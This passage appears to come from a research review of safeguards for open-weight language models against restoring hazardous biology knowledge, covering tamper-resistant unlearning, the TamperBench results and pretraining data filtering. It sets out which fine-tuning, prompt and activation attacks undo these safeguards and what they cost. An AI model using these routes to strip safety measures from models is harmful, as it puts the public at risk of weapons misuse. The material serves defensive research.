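A score of 1 means the model lost all the hazardous knowledge and nothing else. Half of the measure of general ability comes from MT-Bench, which grades written answers and so detects a loss of fluency. The WMDP columns below show the percentage of biology questions answered correctly, and MT-Bench is scored out of 10.

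| Method | WMDP | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 | 0 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

Circuit breaking had the best score of all eight methods and did almost no damage, but tampering restored about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy. TAR resisted tampering best but produced a model that could barely write. Its 36 per cent figure probably makes it look more resistant than it is, because Qi and colleagues got above 60 per cent just by repeating some of the original attacks with the data in a different order. Neither method alone would give a developer a reduced version that is both useful and durable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also covers circuit breaking in models trained on filtered data.

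### TamperBench

Researchers had tested each of these defences with their own attacks and measures, so it was hard to tell which worked best. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have at most eight billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with a published defence such as TAR or circuit breaking. Two kinds of tampering fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an ordinary user might. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one disturbs its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings.

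An automated grader called StrongREJECT then rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most a tenth. Without that limit, the search could select an attack that makes the model comply with every request but leaves it with little knowledge. One attack made Qwen3-8B highly compliant but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent.

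No model withstood all nine attacks. The most effective attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74, and undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so size alone does not protect a model.

TAR did best among the published defences, lowering the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, against about 45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested form, and less strict grading raised the score to 24. TAR did better under a different harmfulness grader, averaging 0.41 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Part of that difference may reflect the damage to the model's general ability, since an incoherent answer also scores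 low for harm. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, preserved general ability. It reduced the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference to the average after malicious fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four changed the average after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the two instruction-tuned models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10 per cent, but the average still stayed at 0.70 or higher.

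These results concern refusal: the tampered models answered requests they had previously refused, using knowledge they had never lost. TamperBench therefore does not directly measure whether removed knowledge comes back. Its results are still relevant to unlearning, because developers can apply several of the protection methods to both refusal and unlearning.

### Why the protection stops near the simulated attempts

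TAR's objective is an average over the attacks that the developer chose to simulate, and it does not reward resistance to any others. An early version was not trained against attacks that fine-tune first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, and its biology score averaged 58.7 per cent after two such attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the training, the average fell to 29.7 per cent. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. But someone has to find each weakness before release, because nobody can patch a copy that a stranger has already downloaded.

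Tamirisa and colleagues also lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, and resistance lasted longer with each increase. Training against 64-step attacks produced resistance to attacks of 500 steps. But each extra simulated step adds to the developer's computing time in every one of the 750 training rounds, while an attacker has to run a longer attack only once.

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against an attack limited to 64 steps and to data of which only 2 per cent was harmful. Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated harmful update has less effect, lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A version of TAR lowered the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every combination of model and defence scored at least 0.82.

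Training against a wider range of simulated attempts would not entirely solve the problem as long as the knowledge stays in the weights. Training against an attack can make the knowledge harder to reach by one route without removing it. Some routes involve no fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* describes two attacks that require few resources and raised the success rate against such defences from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources than they would need to retrain it.

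Published averages can hide successful attacks, and an attacker would use whichever one works. Of the 28 attacks in the first TAR paper, 20 were variations of one kind of fine-tuning on one dataset. Another kind, which trains a small add-on to the model and needs less compute, largely broke the safeguard, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks and hardly affected the average. *TamperTest*, another framework for such evaluations, tests a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

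### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders of these safeguards can reply that no lock is unbreakable. Qi and colleagues mention the TL-15 standard, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for fifteen minutes. Buyers find the rating useful because they know what it covers. Tamirisa and colleagues make a similarly modest case for TAR, as a supplement to other defences that increases the resources an attacker initially needs.

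Removing these safeguards has so far cost very little. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, said that current techniques withstand a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best, and that curating the training data improves this about tenfold. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 10,000 steps on a model with about seven billion parameters cost roughly $200. At that rate, the 500 steps that TAR withstands consistently would cost about $10.

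The post also estimates how strong a safeguard would have to be to allow time for other defences, such as better screening or vaccines. For a safeguard to still cost $10,000 to break three years from now, it would have to cost about $27,000 to break today if only hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year. If training methods also keep improving at their recent pace, the combined factor is 4.2 a year, and the safeguard would have to cost more than $700,000 to break today. The price of training an equivalent model from scratch, which is also falling, limits how expensive a safeguard can be to break. Larger models might be more expensive to restore, but the post's author knew of no published measurements. A $10,000 cost would also be unlikely to deter a group that can afford to produce a weapon in a laboratory.

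Unlike a burglar, who must open each safe separately, a person who restores a model's hazardous knowledge can upload the result for everyone else to download. Thousands of uncensored models already circulate this way. The custodian therefore keeps exclusive access only if restoring the knowledge is beyond the budget of the most capable person willing to share it.

A weak safeguard can still prevent accidents. A clinic that wants to adapt a model without weakening its protections would benefit from the gains that CRL showed after harmless fine-tuning and that Booster showed against a short attack with little harmful data. The same gains would help a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers, where it can limit the number of training steps and inspect the data.

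## Filtering the data before training in the Deep Ignorance models

Safeguards added after pretraining have to hide or guard knowledge that is still in the weights. Filtering avoids this because the model never trains on the hazardous documents. By 2025 several large developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filtering worked.

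*Deep Ignorance* supplies those details for hazardous biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, pretrained a set of models that differ only in how much text on the subject their data contained. They then tried to add the missing knowledge. They also published the models, so researchers on unlearning can compare their results with a model that never learned the subject, a baseline they usually lack.

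### From keyword search to classifier

The filter had to find the relevant documents among more than 400 million, most of them web pages. Running a large language model on each one would have been very expensive, so O'Brien and colleagues started with a keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors, and used a small classifier only on the documents that the search flagged.

The team built the keyword list from 15,231 of the biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected as forget text for the WMDP benchmark. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B searched each paper for scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing, then checked whether each term on its own related to biological risk. The team kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in papers on general biology. That left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses", "virological surveillance",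 "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". A document goes on to the next stage if it contains at least two of them.

On a test set of papers and web pages with known labels, the list flagged 98 per cent of the documents that contained proxy knowledge, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged contained any. For example, it would wrongly flag a hospital's page that mentioned both inactivated vaccines and memory B cells.

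The classifier is meant to keep such pages in the training data. It is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small model for sorting text, trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the original labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts also appear in lectures and news reports, so the team had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. The team also added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier estimates the probability that each part of a document is hazardous, and the filter removes the whole document if any part scores above 0.0105. This threshold of about 1 per cent is so low that the filter also removes many doubtful documents.

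Pretraining had a long phase on web text and a short final phase with more scientific papers and practice questions. The strong filter deleted every document flagged by the keyword list, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the long phase and 9.36 per cent in the final one. The weak filter worked the same way in the long phase but also used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 per cent. Because both filters relied on keywords alone in the long phase, much of the text they removed there was probably harmless.

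The most elaborate version of the filter, with the classifier in both phases, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Training one model took 3.14 × 10²², so the filter added 0.83 per cent. About half of the filter's operations were used to generate synthetic text. The computation required for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model, so it would add a smaller percentage for a larger model trained on the same text.

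### Matched models and cleaned tests

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or word fragments. The filtered models had fewer documents, so they went through their data slightly more than once to reach the same total. All other settings were identical, so any difference in scores should come from the missing documents. Each model took about 15,600 hours of processor time, and a $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining.

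These are research models. The download page for the unfiltered version, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, warns that the models do not follow instructions and often repeat themselves. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, and it reached 52.8 per cent. Publishing it gave an attacker nothing new, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which anyone could already download, scored 72.4 per cent.

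Many of the WMDP questions can be answered from the options alone. Always picking the longest option gives a score of 46 per cent, and three larger models given only the options scored between 50 and 55 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, which left 868. The model with the strong filter still scored 49 per cent on the removed questions, so leaving them in would have made the filter look less effective than it was.

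They also used a harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side. For each of 1,076 questions, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusted it for the answer's length, and counted the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Random guessing also gives 25 per cent on this test.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed exam questions, leaving it with too little practice at answering them. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the model with the weak filter on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, after removing those the keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

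### Scores before any attack

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the two biology tests and the average across MMLU and three general tests of everyday reasoning and reading. The comparison method is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. In some versions the researchers added latent adversarial training (LAT), which also trains the model against disturbances of its activations meant to draw the knowledge out.

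| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking with LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 56.4 |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking | 25.5 | 26.8 | 41.5 | 56.5 |
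| Weak filter, circuit breaking with LAT | 30.0 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 58.0 |

How much the filter removed depends on the test. The weak filter removed 84 per cent of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the answer options were hidden, but only half when they were shown. The strong filter removed the entire lead when the options were hidden. Some of the lead that remained with the options shown may reflect test-taking skill, because the team dropped a question only if all three of the larger models had guessed the answer, and the remaining questions may still contain clues. However, the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing with the options hidden, which left little room to detect a partial loss.

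The strong filter did slightly worse than the weak one with the options shown, but on 868 questions a difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance. Deleting twice as many documents in the final phase had no clear benefit on that test, and it lowered the MMLU score a little. EleutherAI also lists a much lighter filter, which removed only 0.94 per cent of documents in the long phase and 2.02 per cent in the final one. It still lowered the score with the options hidden from 36.3 to 29.4 per cent, erasing about three-fifths of the lead over guessing. The most obviously relevant documents seem to supply much of the knowledge, so a better classifier might achieve the same result by deleting far less.

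Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. The weak filter appears to have improved it, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The gain is poor evidence that filtering helps, because LAMBADA scores swing widely for other reasons. The unfiltered model scored 63 per cent before the final phase of training and 47 per cent afterwards.

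It is less certain whether filtering spares knowledge close to the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues checked school and college biology separately and found only minor effects. They left virology and medical genetics out of that check because these subjects overlap too much with the WMDP questions. But a hospital using the reduced version would want knowledge of these two subjects, and the keyword list deletes many harmless pages about them.

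Attacks that used only prompts gave mixed results. Showing the models 16 sample questions with answers raised the filtered models' scores more than those of the circuit-broken ones. When the researchers searched automatically for a string of text that would draw out correct answers, the filtered models resisted better on average. Combining filtering with circuit breaking also protected against the sample-question attack.

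### Anthropic's filtering study

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month that had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The researchers pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of documents.

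The team compared several ways of finding harmful documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a large and capable model, to judge each text. The test set consisted of Claude's answers to harmless science questions and answers to WMDP questions from a version of Claude without refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at telling the two kinds of answer apart, scoring 0.96 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. The team instead used a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

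The ranking did not carry over to pretraining. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet double-checked the documents that the small model had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic answers in the test set. Because accuracy on sample documents is not enough to judge a filter, a custodian or regulator would also need to see what a model trained on the filtered data can do.

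With the small model as the filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because the 2.9-point drop is a third of the original 8.7-point lead over guessing. Scores for prose, code, MMLU, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly, while the results for mathematics were noisy.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the two filters removed 42 and 46 per cent of the lead on the full, uncleaned set of WMDP biology questions. The studies therefore agree on the direction and roughly on the size of the effect. But Anthropic's unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and Chen and colleagues don't report its parameter count or the share of documents they removed. They also left fine-tuning for future work, so their study provides evidence about selectivity but not durability.

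### Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens

To test durability, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all 24,453 biology papers in the WMDP forget set. These papers are almost ideal material for an attacker because they are the source of the test questions. Each model went through the set twice, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs updated all the weights, and the other two updated only a small add-on. The published curves show the average of all four runs.

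The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of fine-tuning, much as Che and colleagues had found with Llama 3 8B Instruct. The filtered models improved slowly over the whole run. According to EleutherAI's blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, all the models' scores rose, but the filtered models were still noticeably below the unfiltered one at the end. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no final scores. The model with the weak filter would have had to gain 9.0 points with the options shown, and 9.6 with them hidden, to reach the unfiltered model's starting score.

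The methods differed even more clearly when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with harmless text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, whereas the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Since harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge, this is good evidence that the filtered models had none to recover. A clinic that fine-tuned a filtered model on its own records would not restore the missing knowledge by accident, unless the records contained it.

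*Deep Ignorance* describes filtering as more than ten times as resistant as earlier safeguards. That is true when resistance is measured in training steps, but the tests used steps of different sizes. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with 500 steps of up to 128 passages each, or at most 64,000 passages. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering with 10,000 steps of 16 passages each, or 160,000 passages, which is twenty times as many steps but only two and a half times as many passages. They did not run TAR themselves because of its computing requirements and side effects. They instead compared filtering directly with circuit breaking by putting both models through the same attack, and filtering was clearly better.

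The result also seems to apply only to facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from Maini and colleagues, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with sample answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a developer can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness or obedience doesn't depend on any particular document. Filtering could therefore support a custodian whose mandate covers certain technical subjects, but probably not one whose mandate covers harmful behaviour in general.

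### Two readings of the same run

O'Brien and colleagues think the fine-tuning run shows resistance. In the blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, they call a filtered model resistant if its biology score stays below the unfiltered model's after tampering, as it did in this run. They don't promise that filtering would hold up however much good data someone has, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little.

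In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance and estimate the cost at less than $100. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in the original study. They take the 17 hours that the attacks ran on two H200 processors to cover all four runs, and calculate that one run that changes all the weights needs about ten processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour.

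The price of the attack is about right. Pretraining on 550 billion tokens took about 15,600 processor-hours, and the attack used 1/1,800 as many tokens, so at the same speed it would take just under nine hours. Pretraining the model from scratch would cost about $78,000 at the same hourly rate.

It is more doubtful that $50 bought a full recovery. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were still below the unfiltered one, and nothing in their text supports the claim that the gap closed. The disagreement may partly be about whether to compare the filtered models with the unfiltered model before or after it trained on the papers. That training improved the unfiltered model too, so a filtered model could reach the unfiltered model's starting level and still finish below it. That starting level would be enough for an attacker who only wants what the unfiltered model could originally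 do.

Even an incomplete recovery is bad for the proposal, because fine-tuning can easily continue. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more, and that a few thousand extra steps cost very little. They expect data to be the main obstacle. From the $200,000 spent on WMDP, they infer that a good collection of fine-tuning texts might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Dangerous texts could be even harder to assemble than this fairly harmless stand-in.

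The comparison probably overstates the expense. Much of the WMDP money went to experts who wrote and checked questions, while an attacker needs only the papers, which come from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed, but they published their filtering code, and the web collection they started from is public, so someone could use the same approach to collect such documents instead of deleting them. Maiwald and colleagues say their figure applies only if the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model.

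A filtered model is close to the upper limit of durability, because an attacker has to teach it the subject from the start. For a model of this size and an attacker who has the papers, that limit is about the cost of this run, or a small multiple of it. Exceeding it would require a model that is harder to teach than one that never saw the subject, which is what TAR tries to produce.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the model more resistant to fine-tuning attacks by teaching it false biology that an attacker would have to overwrite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the WMDP papers in two versions. One contained errors that a layperson would not notice, and the other replaced the dangerous content with jumbled school-level cell biology. The researchers mixed these texts into the final phase of training. When tested on questions that showed the answer options, the models learned slightly more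 slowly during the fine-tuning attack, but on other tests the false papers often raised the biology scores. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, without giving them a coherent set of wrong beliefs.

### Hazardous text supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. A language model can use information in its prompt even if nothing like it was in the training data, and many current systems can search the web and add what they find to the prompt. Filtering the training data does not keep hazardous information out of the prompt.

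O'Brien and colleagues measured the gap with an open-book exam. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 summaries of papers from the WMDP forget set. Each question was designed so that an expert should know the answer without the summary, while a layperson should find it hard without the summary and easy with it. The models took the exam once without the summaries and once with them.

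The filtered models scored close to guessing without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with them. The test was easier than a real search, which returns a mixture of material, because each prompt contained exactly the right passage and nothing misleading. Still, the models evidently retained enough general biology and reading ability to use a hazardous text when given one, and a developer could hardly remove those abilities without making the model useless.

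Circuit breaking largely closed this gap. It acts on the model's activations while the model processes a text, so it doesn't matter whether the hazardous content comes from the weights or the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving correct answers even when the prompt contained the summary. The two methods therefore complement each other, because filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights and circuit breaking interferes with its use when someone supplies it.

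The combination failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the summaries, as did every other defence they tested. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the summaries in the prompt then supply the information that the filter left out of the training data. Since fine-tuning on Wikipedia text is enough to undo circuit breaking, an attacker might not need hazardous papers for this step. If the weights are open, a small amount of fine-tuning can therefore remove the protection against supplied text.

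*Deep Ignorance* answers in a footnote that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the text can also read it. This is persuasive for the open-book exam questions, since one short summary could answer each of them. It is less persuasive for a project that involves comparing hundreds of papers, adapting a procedure to the available equipment and working out why an experiment failed. A novice could not do that alone even with the papers, but a capable model might be able to.

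One of the lead authors has since withdrawn the argument. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* on LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) attributes the argument to thinking too much about the chatbots of mid-2025. By autumn 2026 O'Brien, who knows how to program, was getting enormous help from AI agents that ran experiments around the clock, so a model could help a lot even with something a person already knew how to do. O'Brien also worries that the paper was "too rosy" about filtering and now considers it insufficient for open-weight models when used alone. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time, but that developers need methods that also stop a model from reasoning about hazardous text, and that nobody yet knows how to make such methods last.

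Filtering also may not stop a model from working out the missing knowledge by reasoning, a concern Barez and colleagues raised about unlearning. A reader of O'Brien's original summary pointed out that someone could avoid mentioning bombs and ask for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. *Deep Ignorance* tests factual knowledge and does not cover such indirect requests, which models this weak would probably have failed with or without the filter.

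A model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage when the model stays on its owner's computers. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of hazardous documents only for trusted users. A custodian could do the same with a published reduced version, and would then guard the database instead of a full version, which somebody would first have to train. The custodian's users might get slightly poorer answers, since the filtered models did not quite match the unfiltered one even when given the right passage.

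## How filtering holds up as models grow

The *Deep Ignorance* models all have 6.9 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Two later studies compared models of many sizes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering sets larger models back further. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) found that the better a model gets at everything else, the less data it needs to regain a skill that its developer withheld. Both results can be true of the same model, though they sound contradictory. Both studies used harmless topics.

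### Filtering single words instead of whole documents

Rathi and Radford withheld medical knowledge from models while trying to preserve their knowledge of biology. Their definition of medicine covers diagnosis, drugs, human physiology, immunology and virology, which is far more than a filter for weapons knowledge would remove. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and made the amount of training text proportional to each model's size.

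A document filter can only keep or delete a whole page. If an article about a greenhouse mentions salmonella in one sentence, the filter must delete the whole article or keep that sentence. A token filter removes only the medical words. Only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no such words. The document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

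Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filtering. Loss masking keeps the medical words in the text as context for what follows, but the model's errors in predicting those medical words do not affect its weights. Removal also replaces each medical word with a marker, so the word never reaches the model.

Nobody had a large set of texts with every medical word labelled, so Rathi and Radford made one with Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. Other researchers had already broken its activations down into thousands of separate features. Rathi and Radford used Claude models to describe these features and pick out the medical ones, and 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring tokens needed only a weak activation, so that the whole of "insert the catheter" would count, not just the last word. Running Gemma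 over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on the labels.

The comparison of the two approaches used models of 521 million parameters, trained with filters that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than the other approach did.

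### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford measured each filtered model's loss on medical papers, or how badly it predicted them, and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

compute slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal. The slowdown grew with model size because medical loss fell more slowly with size in the filtered models than in unfiltered ones.

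These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. Training compute grows with the square of the parameter count when the amount of text grows in proportion to the model. A 30-fold slowdown means that the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extending the unfiltered models' trend line to smaller sizes.

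The token-filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably change. The models did even worse when they had to write an answer. When asked how adults get botulism, one token-filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model's answer correctly connected botulism with food but incorrectly named salmonella as a cause.

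The slowdown compares ways of pretraining a model, but an attacker can fine-tune the finished one far more cheaply.

### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

A developer might want the reduced version to decline medical questions instead of inventing answers, but a model that knows nothing about medicine might fail to recognise those questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal then refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

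The researchers suspect that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why small token-filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text about as well as unfiltered ones, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a reduced version to decline a removed subject as a whole, but would find it hard to make the model treat two removed subjects differently.

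### How many medical papers undo the filter

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until its medical loss matched the unfiltered model's. They compared these models with one treated with RMU, Li and colleagues' unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the document-filtered model 1.5 times as many. Yet before fine-tuning, the RMU model's loss was about three times that of the token-removal model.

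These ratios do not show how much text an attacker needs. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that in *DETER*, using the same medical proxy. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter and counted the PubMed tokens needed to bring each one to the unfiltered model's loss. They also tested their own method, suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the deleted medical documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. The table gives the tokens needed, in millions.

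| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the attacker's token count fell by only about a quarter with document filtering, but its share of the pretraining tokens fell about twelvefold. With token filtering, the count rose while the share fell sixfold. Part of that rise may come from a stricter filter, because Glarou and Jaggi removed 20 per cent of tokens at the largest size and 15 per cent at the others.

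The advantage of token filtering was also smaller than in the earlier study. It required 2.2 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering at about a billion parameters, whereas Rathi and Radford's ratios imply a factor of nearly nine at 1.8 billion. It was also not clearly more selective than document filtering. In the largest models, token filtering raised the loss on medical exam questions by 3.04 and on biology questions by 1.01, compared with 1.27 and 0.44 for document filtering. With both methods, the increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine. Suppression raised the losses by 4.09 and 0.59.

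After suppression, the largest model needed about 2.09 million tokens to learn the medical material, roughly twenty times the 0.10 million needed by a model that had never trained on the medical documents. A safeguard can therefore resist fine-tuning more than filtering alone does. Both amounts are still small, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. At about 6,000 tokens per paper, they equal about 350 papers and 17 papers. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning on the larger amount takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a seventieth of what Qi and colleagues needed to restore a much larger TAR model.

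Matching the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed may also be easier than matching its medical knowledge, because some of the loss disappears once a model learns how medical papers are worded. The token counts could therefore understate how much training an attacker needs to get useful answers.

### Withholding one skill at a time

Recovery may be fast because a well-trained model learns any new material quickly, or because the model had already learned much of the withheld subject from the rest of its data. Marosi and Antal designed their experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

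The researchers worked mostly with skills that a program can verify exactly. In chess, a player whose king is under attack is in check and must respond to the threat. Check occurs on about 7 per cent of boards. A chess model reads a game as a sequence of moves and learns to predict the next one. The researchers chose what fraction of the moves made in response to check would count in training. The model still read the other responses, but its errors in predicting them did not affect its weights, as with loss masking.

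They did the same with ring-closing digits in a text notation for molecules, and with verb agreement and capital city names in web text. In other experiments, they deleted whole documents on a subject. The chess models had up to 3 billion parameters and the web-text models up to 7 billion.

A model that has trained longer will be better at most things, which could distort the comparison. Marosi and Antal therefore compared models with the same background loss, meaning models that predict everything outside the withheld skill equally well. They measure this loss in nats, and when it falls by 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct next token about 1.5 times its former probability.

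Chess models trained on only 10 per cent of the replies to check needed a background loss 0.29 to 0.49 nats lower than models trained on all of them to reach the same skill. This delay barely changed between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters. In web text, results from models of up to 1 billion parameters predicted the delays of six skills at 7 billion with an average error of 0.058 nats. A developer could therefore use small models to estimate how much withholding part of the data will delay a skill in a larger one, at least for skills like these.

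### Learning a withheld skill from allowed data

Because these chess models had still been trained on replies to check, Marosi and Antal trained others only on games without any checks. They then tested the new models on the first check in games the models had not seen. The models ranked the player's actual reply highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for fully trained models and 29 per cent for random choice.

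The models were much less likely to respond to the check at all. They gave only about half their probability to legal moves, compared with 85 to 91 per cent for fully trained models. They had learned from ordinary play which replies were good, but not that they had to make one. When the researchers added the withheld replies back into a related model's training, it quickly shifted its probability to legal moves, but its ranking of the legal replies did not change.

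Much of the skill came from closely related positions, in which the king is not in check but moving a certain piece would expose it. When Marosi and Antal also withheld the training signal on those positions, the contribution from the rest of the data fell by 63 per cent, compared with 19 to 33 per cent when they withheld random positions. A filter that deletes only the most dangerous virology papers may likewise leave related papers that teach part of the same material.

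However, not every skill can be learned this way. Without training on ring closure, the molecule model gave the correct closing digit a probability of 0.0004. Even in chess, a small model trained to answer attacks by knights became much better at that but slightly worse in positions where the only legal reply was to block the check. The rules of chess are the same in every game, so a model can work out much of king safety from other positions. An arbitrary fact, such as which mutation has a certain effect, may be impossible to work out from the allowed data.

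### Why the gap widens

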